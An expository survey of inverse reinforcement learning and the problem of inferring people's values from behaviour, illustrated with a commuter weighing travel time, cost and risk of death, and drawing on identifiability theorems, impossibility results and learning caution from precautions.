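Under the theorem, two such records determine the reward up to an added constant if the two environments or discount factors differ enough that no other change to the reward would leave the behaviour unchanged in both. The learner must know both discount factors, how actions lead to consequences in both settings, how noisy the choices are and the complete choice probabilities. Both records must also come from the same reward function. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the observed probabilities can cause large errors in the reward. In the transport example, ice that raised the train's risk only to 1.1 in 10 million would satisfy the theorem,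 but an estimate from 200 winter journeys would then have a margin of error of about \$40 million either way.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a designer can run. For $n$ situations, the designer stacks the transition probabilities and discount factors of both settings into one matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank $2n - 1$. The test doesn't use behavioural data, so the designer can run it before collecting any demonstrations. It extends to any number of demonstrators. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the value needed for identifiability.

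Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose circumstances change while her values stay fixed, such as the commuter when winter comes. This may seem more realistic than looking for two people with identical values in different circumstances.

### When a rule limits the choice

People often act under rules that can hide how much they want something. Suppose a limit on crowding lets each commuter take the train on at most three days in four. Someone for whom the train is better by \$2 would take it on 88% of days if she could, so she uses her full allowance of 75%. A learner that ignores the rule would estimate the train's advantage at only \$1.10 and the value of a minute at 41 cents. A learner that accounts for the rule can establish only that these figures are minimums.

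The numbers come from an example in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which extends the theory to demonstrators under safety constraints. They show that whenever a constraint binds, more reward functions fit the behaviour than would fit without it. They also ask when a learned reward will still give the right behaviour after the constraints are relaxed or tightened and the consequences of actions shift slightly. Under their assumptions, which include noise of a suitable form, it will do so if and only if the learner has recovered the reward up to a constant, so reproducing the behaviour under the original constraints isn't enough.

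This matters for background values because rules often keep them from varying. Safety standards are part of the reason the commuters' record contains no dangerous trains. If someone relaxed those standards, a machine that plans journeys would need the weight that commuters give to safety, which the standards had kept out of the record.

### Counting surprises

None of these results covers how a machine should act while it is still learning. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine that serves one person through a series of tasks. In each task she wants to maximise the sum of two rewards, $\theta_* + R$. The task reward $R$, such as a reward for parking in a given space, is known and changes from task to task. The intrinsic reward $\theta_*$ is unknown and stays the same throughout. It covers things like her health, finances and moral principles,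 which she may not be able to spell out.

In one protocol the learner chooses the tasks. Each task lets the person stay in a state or move to a reference state worth zero, with a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays, the state's intrinsic reward plus the bonus is at least zero. The learner then adjusts the bonus and halves the remaining range of possible rewards, and it can do this for all states at once. The number of tasks needed to find the rewards to within $\epsilon$ therefore grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, however many states there are. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find them all to within 0.01.

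In the other protocol the world sets the tasks, in the worst possible order if need be. For each task the learner proposes a plan. If the plan is worse than the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of weights that might be hers and plans as if the centre were correct. Each surprise shows that the true weights lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so it discards the other half and fits a new ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ features, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$ each time, and the total number of surprises can never exceed

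$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

In the transport example, which has three features, suppose the learner allows for weights of up to \$10 million per death, and a plan surprises the commuter if it costs her more than \$1 by her own values. Then $\epsilon$ is $10^{-7}$, and the bound is about 430 surprises over a lifetime of journeys. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some constant multiple of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ surprises.

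This guarantee covers the learner's behaviour, not whether it ever finds $\theta_*$. If the commuter only ever faces her ordinary summer journey, the learner soon stops surprising her but never learns her weight on death. The bound still holds because it allows for the further surprises that would come if somebody opened the 10-minute service.

### Features that nobody can change

The best defence of this view is that a weight matters only if some action depends on it. If no action can change a feature, every plan scores the same on it, and a machine that has the weight completely wrong still chooses the best plan. Amin and colleagues make this point about adding a constant to any reward. They regard identifying the reward up to such differences as the whole task, because those differences would never affect a choice.

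Rolland and colleagues have the most convincing demonstration. They prove that if the situation includes a variable the demonstrator cannot affect, such as the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify an unrestricted reward function. They then simulate an agent on a grid where the wind pushes it around. After the learner observed experts under four wind patterns, its inferred reward was still wrong, and observing more experts would not have narrowed it down. But planning with that reward under a new wind pattern produced the same behaviour as planning with the true reward.

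They found the same in a model of a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The company's behaviour in two environments did not determine the reward, but it was enough to predict correctly what the company would do in a third, where productivity was far more volatile. When they specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the learner recovered all three weights exactly.

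Rolland and colleagues also prove when this kind of transfer works. Rewards learned in two environments are safe to use in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the reward down any further. A new tram as safe as the train and the bus would meet this condition, so a learner with only the summer record could safely plan tram journeys. The 10-minute service does not meet it, because the learner would find out a great deal about $w_d$ by watching commuters refuse that service. The learner can't safely plan with the service until it has seen them do so.

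So the reply is right about features that nobody can control, but it doesn't cover safety, because the machine's choices can change the risk of death even though no choice in the record did. Which features "no action can change" also depends on who is acting, and there are fewer such features as machines gain options that the demonstrators never had.

### Where the variation would have to come from

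All these theorems require variation in the feature itself. Amin and colleagues show that a constant feature cancels out even when the learner can set any task reward, if it can't alter the environment. Subsidising the train in summer would reveal the value of a minute very precisely but wouldn't improve the estimate of the value of a life. Their measure of how varied the options are also implies that pinning down three weights in one fixed environment requires at least four options.

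The defender's strongest argument rests on the natural variation of the icy winter, which causes no extra deaths because the ice comes anyway. But the learner must estimate a weight from risk differences of 2 in 10 million, then apply it to a service whose extra risk is 500 times as large. If the commuter's dislike of risk isn't proportional to the risk, the estimate could be badly off where it matters most. Even so, a rough figure of \$10 million is far better than zero, and it would be enough to keep her off the 10-minute service.

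Deliberately creating the variation is harder to defend. The 200 winter journeys expose a commuter to an extra 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. If an experimenter imposed that risk on all 500,000 commuters in a city to learn each one's weight, about ten of them would die. Experimenting on 1,000 people would probably kill nobody, but the learner would get only a typical weight and would have to assume it for everyone else.

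The newest work makes the choice of environments more efficient. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that cycles through a list of environments until its estimate is reliable, then requests demonstrations wherever it expects to gain the most information. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It assumes that the learner already knows every relevant feature.

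Their measure of information has an awkward consequence for fatal risks. In a choice between two services, with $\beta$ at 1, the information about $w_d$ is

$$P(\text{train})\,P(\text{bus})\,(\Delta p)^2$$

where $\Delta p$ is the difference in the risk of death. A service ten times as dangerous, with a discount large enough to keep the choice evenly balanced, gives a hundred times as much information per journey. A learner that seeks information and nothing else will therefore favour the most dangerous experiments on its list. The designer can leave those off, but Villin and colleagues then guarantee good behaviour in other environments only up to an "irreducible bias". Robotics laboratories can vary friction, and driving simulators can vary the state of the road, without hurting anyone. But a driver in a simulator knows that she can't die there.

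Waiting for surprises can fail even in the version where the learner submits its plan first, because the commuter can veto the 10-minute service before boarding only if she recognises the danger. Amin and colleagues say that a bad plan arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't notice it is bad. That is reasonable for a dull route, but a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is easy to miss and still worth objecting to. The bound also gives every surprise equal weight, whether it is an overpriced ticket or a fatal crash.

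They then consider a more realistic version in which the learner acts and the person corrects it afterwards, taking over from where it went wrong. The learner updates only after a batch of mistakes, because a single demonstration is too noisy, and the bound grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Learning from mistakes in this way is tolerable when they are minor, such as bad parking, but a fatal mistake may kill the person who is supposed to take over.

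Some background values are not tested even when the seasons change. The air in the town is breathable on every route all year, so nobody has ever chosen between breathable air and a faster journey, and it would be wrong to force that choice on anyone. How much the commuters would give up to keep the air breathable is a fact about choices they would make. Russell's principle admits such choices as evidence, but a learner that relies on watching will never see them and would have to ask the commuters.

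## The view that no amount of behaviour settles what people value

The results on varied environments assume that the learner knows how the commuter gets from what she wants to what she does. Without that knowledge, even a complete record of what she would do in every possible situation might not be enough to determine what she values.

### Bob, who smokes

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or he may expect to relapse whatever he tries. A learner can explain his behaviour equally well by giving smoking a positive weight in his reward function or by giving it no weight and assuming he is addicted. Both explanations predict that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow and turn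 down the treatment, but a machine trying to help him should act differently depending on which is true. If it assumes he values smoking, it might offer him cigarettes at odd moments, which Steinhardt and Evans think it should not do.

Observing Bob in more situations doesn't help, because the theory that he values smoking already predicts his choices well in a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss his true values even with endless data from random hypothetical situations. People choose between the two theories using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others care about, both of which are hard to write down as formal assumptions.

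A defender of learning from behaviour could answer that the record should include what Bob would choose after long thought and expert advice. Steinhardt and Evans mention this proposal. If such choices do indicate true values, predicting them would be enough. But somebody would still have to tell the learner to infer Bob's values from his considered choice rather than from his morning cigarette.

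### What the person knew and could do

More ordinary mistakes cause the same problem. If someone walks to a closed café, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, the learner infers that he likes resetting them. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if the learner is wrong about which actions are available to a person, it may conclude that she strongly values not taking an action she could never have taken.

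Both kinds of mistake could occur with the private van, which saves \$3 on the bus fare and adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of death. Suppose the commuter uses a wheelchair and the van has no ramp. She never takes it, and a learner that assumes she could board it infers that she values her life at \$300,000 or more. Or suppose she can board the van and takes it because nobody has told her how dangerous it is. The learner then infers that she values her life at \$300,000 or less.

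The winter record has the same weakness. A commuter who takes the train on half of winter days values avoiding death at \$10 million only if she believes the published risks. If she exaggerates every risk tenfold, she values it at \$1 million. As long as the risks are small, both versions of her make the same choices on every journey in every season. But they would want different things from a machine that knows the true risks, because removing a 1 in 1 million risk is worth \$10 to the first and \$1 to the second. The second, who thinks the risk is ten times larger, would also pay up to \$10 to remove it herself.

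### A complete table of choices

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano sets aside the practical obstacles by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem far from solved.

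The table already lets the learner predict everything she does, so improving its predictions can't guide it any further. A machine that copies the table will do exactly as well as she does. To do better on her behalf, it has to follow the table except where she makes mistakes, and the table doesn't show which entries are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair".

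He doubts that anyone can write such a model down. He thinks adding random noise to rational choice is far too simple, because human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. He allows an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Trading ten minutes against three dollars seems to be such a task, but weighing risks of 1 in 10 million probably isn't, since people judge small probabilities badly.

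### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, turn this worry into a theorem. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner knows her whole policy $\pi$ from the start. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if

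$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$, so it is compatible with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and such a planner is hardly a serious model of a person.

Other compatible pairs are harder to dismiss. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

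$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a perfect planner pursuing $R$ fits the behaviour, so does an anti-rational planner that has the reward $-R$ and always takes the worst action by that reward.

Suppose the commuter can take either the ordinary train or the 10-minute service, which carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and she always takes the train. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| How she chooses | Reward of train | Reward of new service | What a competent machine would book |
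| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the better option | 1 | −1 | Train |
| Takes the worse option | −1 | 1 | New service |
| Takes the train whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

Noisy choice doesn't remove the ambiguity, because reversing both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves every term of the noisily rational formula unchanged:

$$e^{\beta R(a)} = e^{(-\beta)(-R(a))}$$

A commuter with a negative $\beta$ and reversed values therefore has the same choice probabilities in every environment. Researchers take $\beta$ to be positive because they assume people tend to choose what they want, and no record of choices could confirm this.

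Armstrong and Mindermann also work out how badly a machine could do if it took every compatible reward seriously. Write $V_R$ for the total reward its plan earns under $R$, and $V^*_R$ for the most that any plan could earn. The same plan earns $-V_R$ under the opposite reward, so its two shortfalls add up to

$$(V^*_R - V_R) + (V^*_{-R} + V_R) = V^*_R + V^*_{-R}$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst possible results under $R$, and the machine's plan doesn't affect it. So under one of the two rewards, the plan must fall short by at least half that gap.

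### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Data often fit many theories, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The published version of the theorem, Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argues that this approach fails when inferring preferences from behaviour. It measures the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

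Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for any compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that limit, because they add only a few lines to a program for the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

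A realistic pair would presumably need a much longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For instance, an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the program would have to include that difference. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex. They support this partly with evidence that people disagree, between cultures and even with themselves, about which behaviour is rational.

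The theorem's most worrying consequence is that simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the true explanation to its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than a minus sign to the program. This doesn't depend on the conjecture, since it would hold even if the true explanation were as short as the absurd ones. It does require a programming language in which operations such as negation are short to write. Someone could invent a language that made the right answer shortest, but only if they already knew the right answer.

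To choose between compatible pairs, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These cannot come from observation, because the pairs predict the same observations. In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot and looks at the floor. If the learner assumes that embarrassment is a sign of having failed at something one wanted, it can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the learner must not then treat avoiding embarrassment as the goal. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone has acted irrationally.

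The anti-rational commuter is therefore not much of a problem in practice. We can rule her out by assuming that people usually prefer what they choose, and hardly anyone would object to that assumption. But the assumption doesn't settle Bob's case, because a man with one addiction may still choose sensibly about almost everything else.

### How this differs from a constant feature

The learner could not infer from the summer record how much the commuter values safety, even if she were perfectly rational and the learner knew it. Watching her in winter solves that problem.

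Unlike the problem of untested values, the planner problem goes away if the learner knows how the commuter plans. Observing more winters doesn't solve it, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows her behaviour in all situations. A learner can therefore have either problem without the other, and one that watches real commuters only in summer has both.

The two can also interact. Suppose the commuter wrongly believes in summer that the bus carries a 2 in 10 million risk, twice the train's, and she values avoiding death at \$10 million. This belief makes the train \$1 more attractive to her. If she takes it on 88% of days, a minute is worth 40 cents to her, but a learner that assumes she knows the published risks will estimate 50 cents. A learner that accounted for her mistake would get some evidence of how much she values safety, even though the true risk never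 varied in the record.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a related example. A rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a learner can infer nothing about the rewards from the move. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so a learner who knows about her bias can infer which reward is larger.

### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

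Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, report that whether a learner can rely on a nearly correct choice rule depends on what is wrong with the rule. Inference that assumes perfect rationality is highly sensitive to errors, while inference that assumes noisily rational choice tolerates at least moderate ones. They find that neither method tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what each action leads to.

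In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far wrong assumptions can push the inferred reward from the true one. The distance between two rewards is 0 when both rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the rewards are opposites. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the consequences of actions, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. A tiny change in the observed choice probabilities can be worse, because no continuous choice rule, including the noisily rational one, then guarantees any distance below 1.

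The commuter who chooses between staying at home, worth 0, and walking to the station shows how this can happen. Suppose the station and work are each worth 1 to her and her true discount factor is 0.91, so the log-odds that she sets out are 1.91. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90. One reward that fits perfectly under that assumption puts the station at 901.91 and work at −1,000:

$$901.91 - 0.90 \times 1000 = 1.91$$

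With the correct discount factor, the same reward values the trip at −8.09, so a machine using it would keep her at home.

This worst case relies on two enormous rewards that nearly cancel. A designer could exclude such rewards, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward is still among them. The winter estimate is much less sensitive to error. It has a single weight on risk, and a 10% error in the published risk changes the estimated value of avoiding death by about 10%.

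A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm in their analysis, because it only scales all the rewards up or down together. It does matter in the commuter calculations, which fix the weight on a dollar at 1, so the rewards can't all scale together. A learner that set $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 1 would estimate that she values a minute at 70 cents instead of 50.

### Preferences as states of mind

Philosophers and economists argued about inferring values from behaviour before anyone tried to automate it. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen objected that people also choose according to rules and conventions, so their behaviour can misrepresent what they want. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both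 do. If both keep quiet because they follow a rule against informing, they behave as though each cared about the other's sentence, when each may care only about his own. Sen thought economists overestimated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them and underestimated how hard it is to infer preferences from behaviour.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences are judgements about how alternatives compare in light of everything that matters to the person. These judgements lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Romeo kills himself while Juliet is alive, but he believes she is dead, so it would be absurd to infer that he prefers death to a life with her. The example of the commuter who exaggerates risks tenfold illustrates the same point with numbers.

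Johanna Thoma replies in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) that arguments like Hausman's establish less than he supposes. She accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs to describe the options those people are choosing between. Romeo, for example, believes he is choosing between death and life without Juliet. But she argues that once an economist has described the options that way, a preference can still be a pattern in Romeo's choices, and the economist need not say what else goes on in Romeo's head.

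Her defence works well for economists who want to explain or predict choices, but it is less useful for a machine that acts on someone's behalf. If a preference is a pattern in choices, then Bob prefers smoking, and the designer still has to decide whether the machine should give him what he prefers in that sense. The machine also needs a source for its description of the options. To learn that Romeo thinks Juliet is dead, it needs evidence about his beliefs, and his choices alone may not provide it.

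### Assuming the errors or learning them

Researchers in machine learning have mostly responded by trying to model human error better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between adding detail to the model of the person by hand and learning that model from data.

Steinhardt and Evans show that modelling a person's biases can change what a learner infers about her values. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. After six days, a learner that allows only for random noise in her choices is very confident that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finishes on the final day, its estimate returns roughly to where it began, because it can explain the whole sequence only as a very noisy choice. A learner that also allows for a tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort never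 becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Other work models different failings. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan a little, act and then plan again, which lets a machine infer what someone was trying to do even when the plan fails. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against assigning the same reliability to every answer to a question that invites bias, since that also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that even noisily rational choice requires a person to know exactly how good each option is. Its general result is that an observer can recover only the preferred action in each situation for people who are still learning to choose well.

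Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding biases one at a time will never produce a complete model of how preferences lead to behaviour, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. Such a model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They still needed some assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the learner is given the true reward for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to rational. They modelled the planner with a neural network and tested it on twelve simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes. Some demonstrators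 were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half were also noisy. They scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the available true reward the plan collected.

| How the learner treated the planner | Average share of available reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
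| Learned it, starting from perfect rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned it without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore beat assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the score for a perfectly rational demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner also did better on each of the biased demonstrators without noise. The researchers conclude that the benefit of learning biases is smaller than the loss from approximate planning, and they recommend a middle ground that combines data with what psychologists already know. Their results are more favourable to learning when noise is included, since the exact planner scored only 8.7% on a noisily rational demonstrator and averaged 71.9% across all twelve demonstrators.

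No real people took part, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption the method depends on. Learning from known rewards has a further difficulty with background values, because someone has to supply tasks in which the learner already knows how much the demonstrator cares about safety.

The learner that scored 2.6% did not start by assuming that the demonstrators were nearly rational. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, this learner predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming near-rationality. It predicted behaviour better even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

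## The view that untested values leave indirect traces

The commuters' record shows only which service each of them took. On the way, a commuter may have held the handrail on the stairs and waited behind the yellow line on the platform. These precautions require a little time or effort, and she takes them to avoid accidents. A learner that saw her take them would have some evidence that she wants to stay alive, even if the train and the bus were equally safe.

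This is compatible with the cancellation in the summer record. A precaution changes the risk, so the risk is no longer constant once the learner counts precautions among her options. People who hold this view think that people take precautions all the time, so a learner often needs neither an icy winter nor a dangerous experiment.

Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 30 km/h along 300 metres of road outside a school. This takes her 14 seconds longer, which costs her 12 cents if she values a minute at 50 cents. If she believes that slowing down cuts the risk of killing a child by 5 in 100 million, she values avoiding that death at \$2.4 million or more. She could have slowed further, to 20 km/h, for another 15 cents. If she believes this would have cut the risk by only a further 5 in a billion, she values avoiding the death at no more than \$30 million. Economists infer money values from people's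 safety choices in much the same way. Because the driver chooses how careful to be, she reveals an upper limit as well as the kind of lower limit that the commuter revealed by refusing the dangerous van.

### A cliff and a careful player

In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) built a learner that uses this kind of evidence. They point out that a young animal can learn to fear a predator from its parent's reaction, without seeing the predator kill anything. Similarly, someone operating a robot may slow it down when a person is nearby. A learner that ignores such care has trouble distinguishing catastrophes from nuisances, since a competent demonstrator avoids both.

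Their test environment is a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the run with a very large penalty, and reaching the goal ends it with a medium reward. Every move carries a small penalty and may go in a random direction. In the version with care, each action pairs a direction with a level of care $c$. The move goes as intended with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$, so each extra level halves the chance of a slip, and the penalty for the move rises in proportion to $c$.

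A single move beside the cliff shows why this helps. Let each level of care cost $k$, let a slip lead over the edge with probability $q$, and let a fall cost $L$. Ignoring everything that happens afterwards, a rational demonstrator picks the $c$ that minimises $kc + qL2^{-c}$. If she picks level $c$ when she could have picked one level lower or higher, then

$$\frac{k\,2^c}{q} \le L \le \frac{k\,2^{c+1}}{q}$$

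If each level subtracts 1 point and one slip in four goes over the edge, a demonstrator who uses level 5 must count a fall as a loss of between 128 and 256 points, and one who uses level 10 must count it as a loss of between 4,096 and 8,192. The learner can therefore distinguish a bad fall from a terrible one without seeing either. If the demonstrator uses the highest level, the learner can infer only a lower limit on the loss.

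For comparison, Hanslope and Aitchison used a method without care levels that is guaranteed to find the true reward with unlimited data. After 10,000 runs by a simulated agent, the method had located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. They think it probably needed far more runs. As with the van, an agent that chooses noisily rarely steps off the cliff whether the penalty is large or enormous.

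They then gave a simulated agent 14 levels of care and had it follow the best possible policy. From 100 runs, their learner recovered the severity of the fall. One of the authors also played 10 runs of a game version, in which holding down an arrow key for longer made a move more careful but lost more points. Because people don't play perfectly, the learner for this version looked for rewards that made the player's usual choices look best, without requiring every choice to be optimal. Its estimates varied considerably, but they showed that falling was catastrophic.

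The comparison changes the source of the agent's errors as well as the care levels. The baseline agent's errors came only from noisy choices, while the careful agent chose perfectly and erred only by slipping. The care levels probably explain much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. In the 100-run test, Hanslope and Aitchison also capped the rewards at 1,000, which supplied a scale. The runs alone can show only how bad a fall is compared with other things, such as having to take care.

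A more serious limit is that the player explicitly selected a level of care, which the learner could see, whereas a driver approaching a school doesn't state how careful she is being. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that later work could infer care from how fast people act. But the driver may have slowed down because of a speed camera, or to look for a parking space. As with the commuter who exaggerated every risk, the learner also has to know how dangerous she thinks the road is.

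### Reading caution from real recordings

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, infer caution from the distance people keep between objects. They filmed a participant moving things around a table in seven videos, each lasting between 30 seconds and two minutes. In one, for instance, the participant carries a cup past a stove. From the distances in the videos, the learner estimates how safe it is to bring a pair of objects $\phi$ within a distance $d$ of each other:

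$$v(d,\phi) = P(\text{closer than } d \mid \text{safe}, \phi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \phi)$$

The first factor, taken from the videos, is the share of safe handling that took place at less than that distance. The second is a prior from a large language model, which rates how risky each pair of objects is. Bayes' theorem would also divide by how often the objects come that close, safely or not. Chen and colleagues point out that this frequency is impossible to calculate without unsafe examples. They leave it out by assuming that, apart from safety and the task, the distance between two objects doesn't depend on what they are.

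They report that the combined estimate matches human judgements better than either factor alone. However, the participant had been asked to move the objects safely, so the videos don't show whether the participant would have taken the same care unasked. The resulting scores are also only relative. A robot could learn from them to keep a knife further from a person than it keeps a cereal box, but not how much time that extra distance is worth.

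Driving offers records of caution on a much larger scale, because people supervising automated cars take over when they dislike what the car is doing. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes such takeovers as a way to collect safety-critical examples without real accidents. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often step in too late, or when the car's plan was fine, so a model that copies them directly may learn to react late or to abandon good manoeuvres.

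Ren and colleagues therefore create alternatives by moving the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the car's own plans. A second model scores the alternatives. If one scores sufficiently higher than what happened in the six seconds before the takeover, the car learns from it instead of the recorded driving. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, this method raised the car's success rate from 70.87% to 81.60%, while copying the drivers directly gave 75.30%.

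In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) also try to learn about danger before the machine reaches it. They predict where the machine would have gone without the intervention and assume the person would have made the same correction at each of the next several steps. Looking further ahead covers more dangerous situations but makes that assumption more likely to be wrong.

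These methods can make a car drive better without revealing how much anyone values safety. In the raw logs that Ren and colleagues collected, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation and 22.3% concerned avoiding obstacles. Their method marks the driving just before a takeover as undesirable whether the car was about to miss a turning or hit a street cleaner. A learner would need a more graded signal, such as how hard the driver braked, to distinguish the two by severity.

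Near misses help with a different part of the problem, estimating the risk of a crash. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) notes that most ordinary driving datasets contain only safe driving. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes, and argues that near misses make estimates of crash risk more precise. A better estimate doesn't show how much drivers mind the risk, but the calculation about the school needs both the risk and the driver's response. Accurate evidence about danger can also make a machine less cautious. In *The Case for Negative Data*, adding written crash reports reduced the excessive caution of a safety monitor built on a model that interprets images and text.

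### What a room reveals about its occupant

Sometimes the learner doesn't need to see the precaution. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. A robot that is rewarded only for reaching the door will walk into the vase and break it. But Alice has been walking around the room too, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

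The algorithm that Shah and colleagues built on this idea is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It sees one state of the room, $s_0$, and none of Alice's actions. For any set of weights $w$, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have acted over the previous $T$ steps and left the room as it is:

$$P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid w)$$

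RLSP calculates the probability of each past by assuming that Alice's choices were noisily rational and that the learner knows what every action leads to. It then adjusts the weights to make the observed room as likely as possible, with a prior that discourages extreme weights.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and going round the vase lowers her reward by 1 unit each time. With $\beta$ at 1, if she were indifferent to vases she would go round on 27% of crossings, so the chance of finding the vase intact would be about 2 in a million. If breaking it lowered her reward by 5 units, the chance would be 83%. A learner that started undecided between these possibilities and found the vase intact would become almost certain that she cares. It would learn little about how much, because a penalty of 50 units would raise the chance only from 83% to nearly 100%, so its estimate of the weight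 would depend largely on its prior.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the same inference as a choice among possible states of the world. In its example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet that has no footprints on it. People must have avoided walking on the carpet, so the robot should too. This inference works only because walking on the carpet would have left footprints. In Alice's room, the carpets would look the same however often she had walked on them, so the room contains no evidence of what she thinks about carpets.

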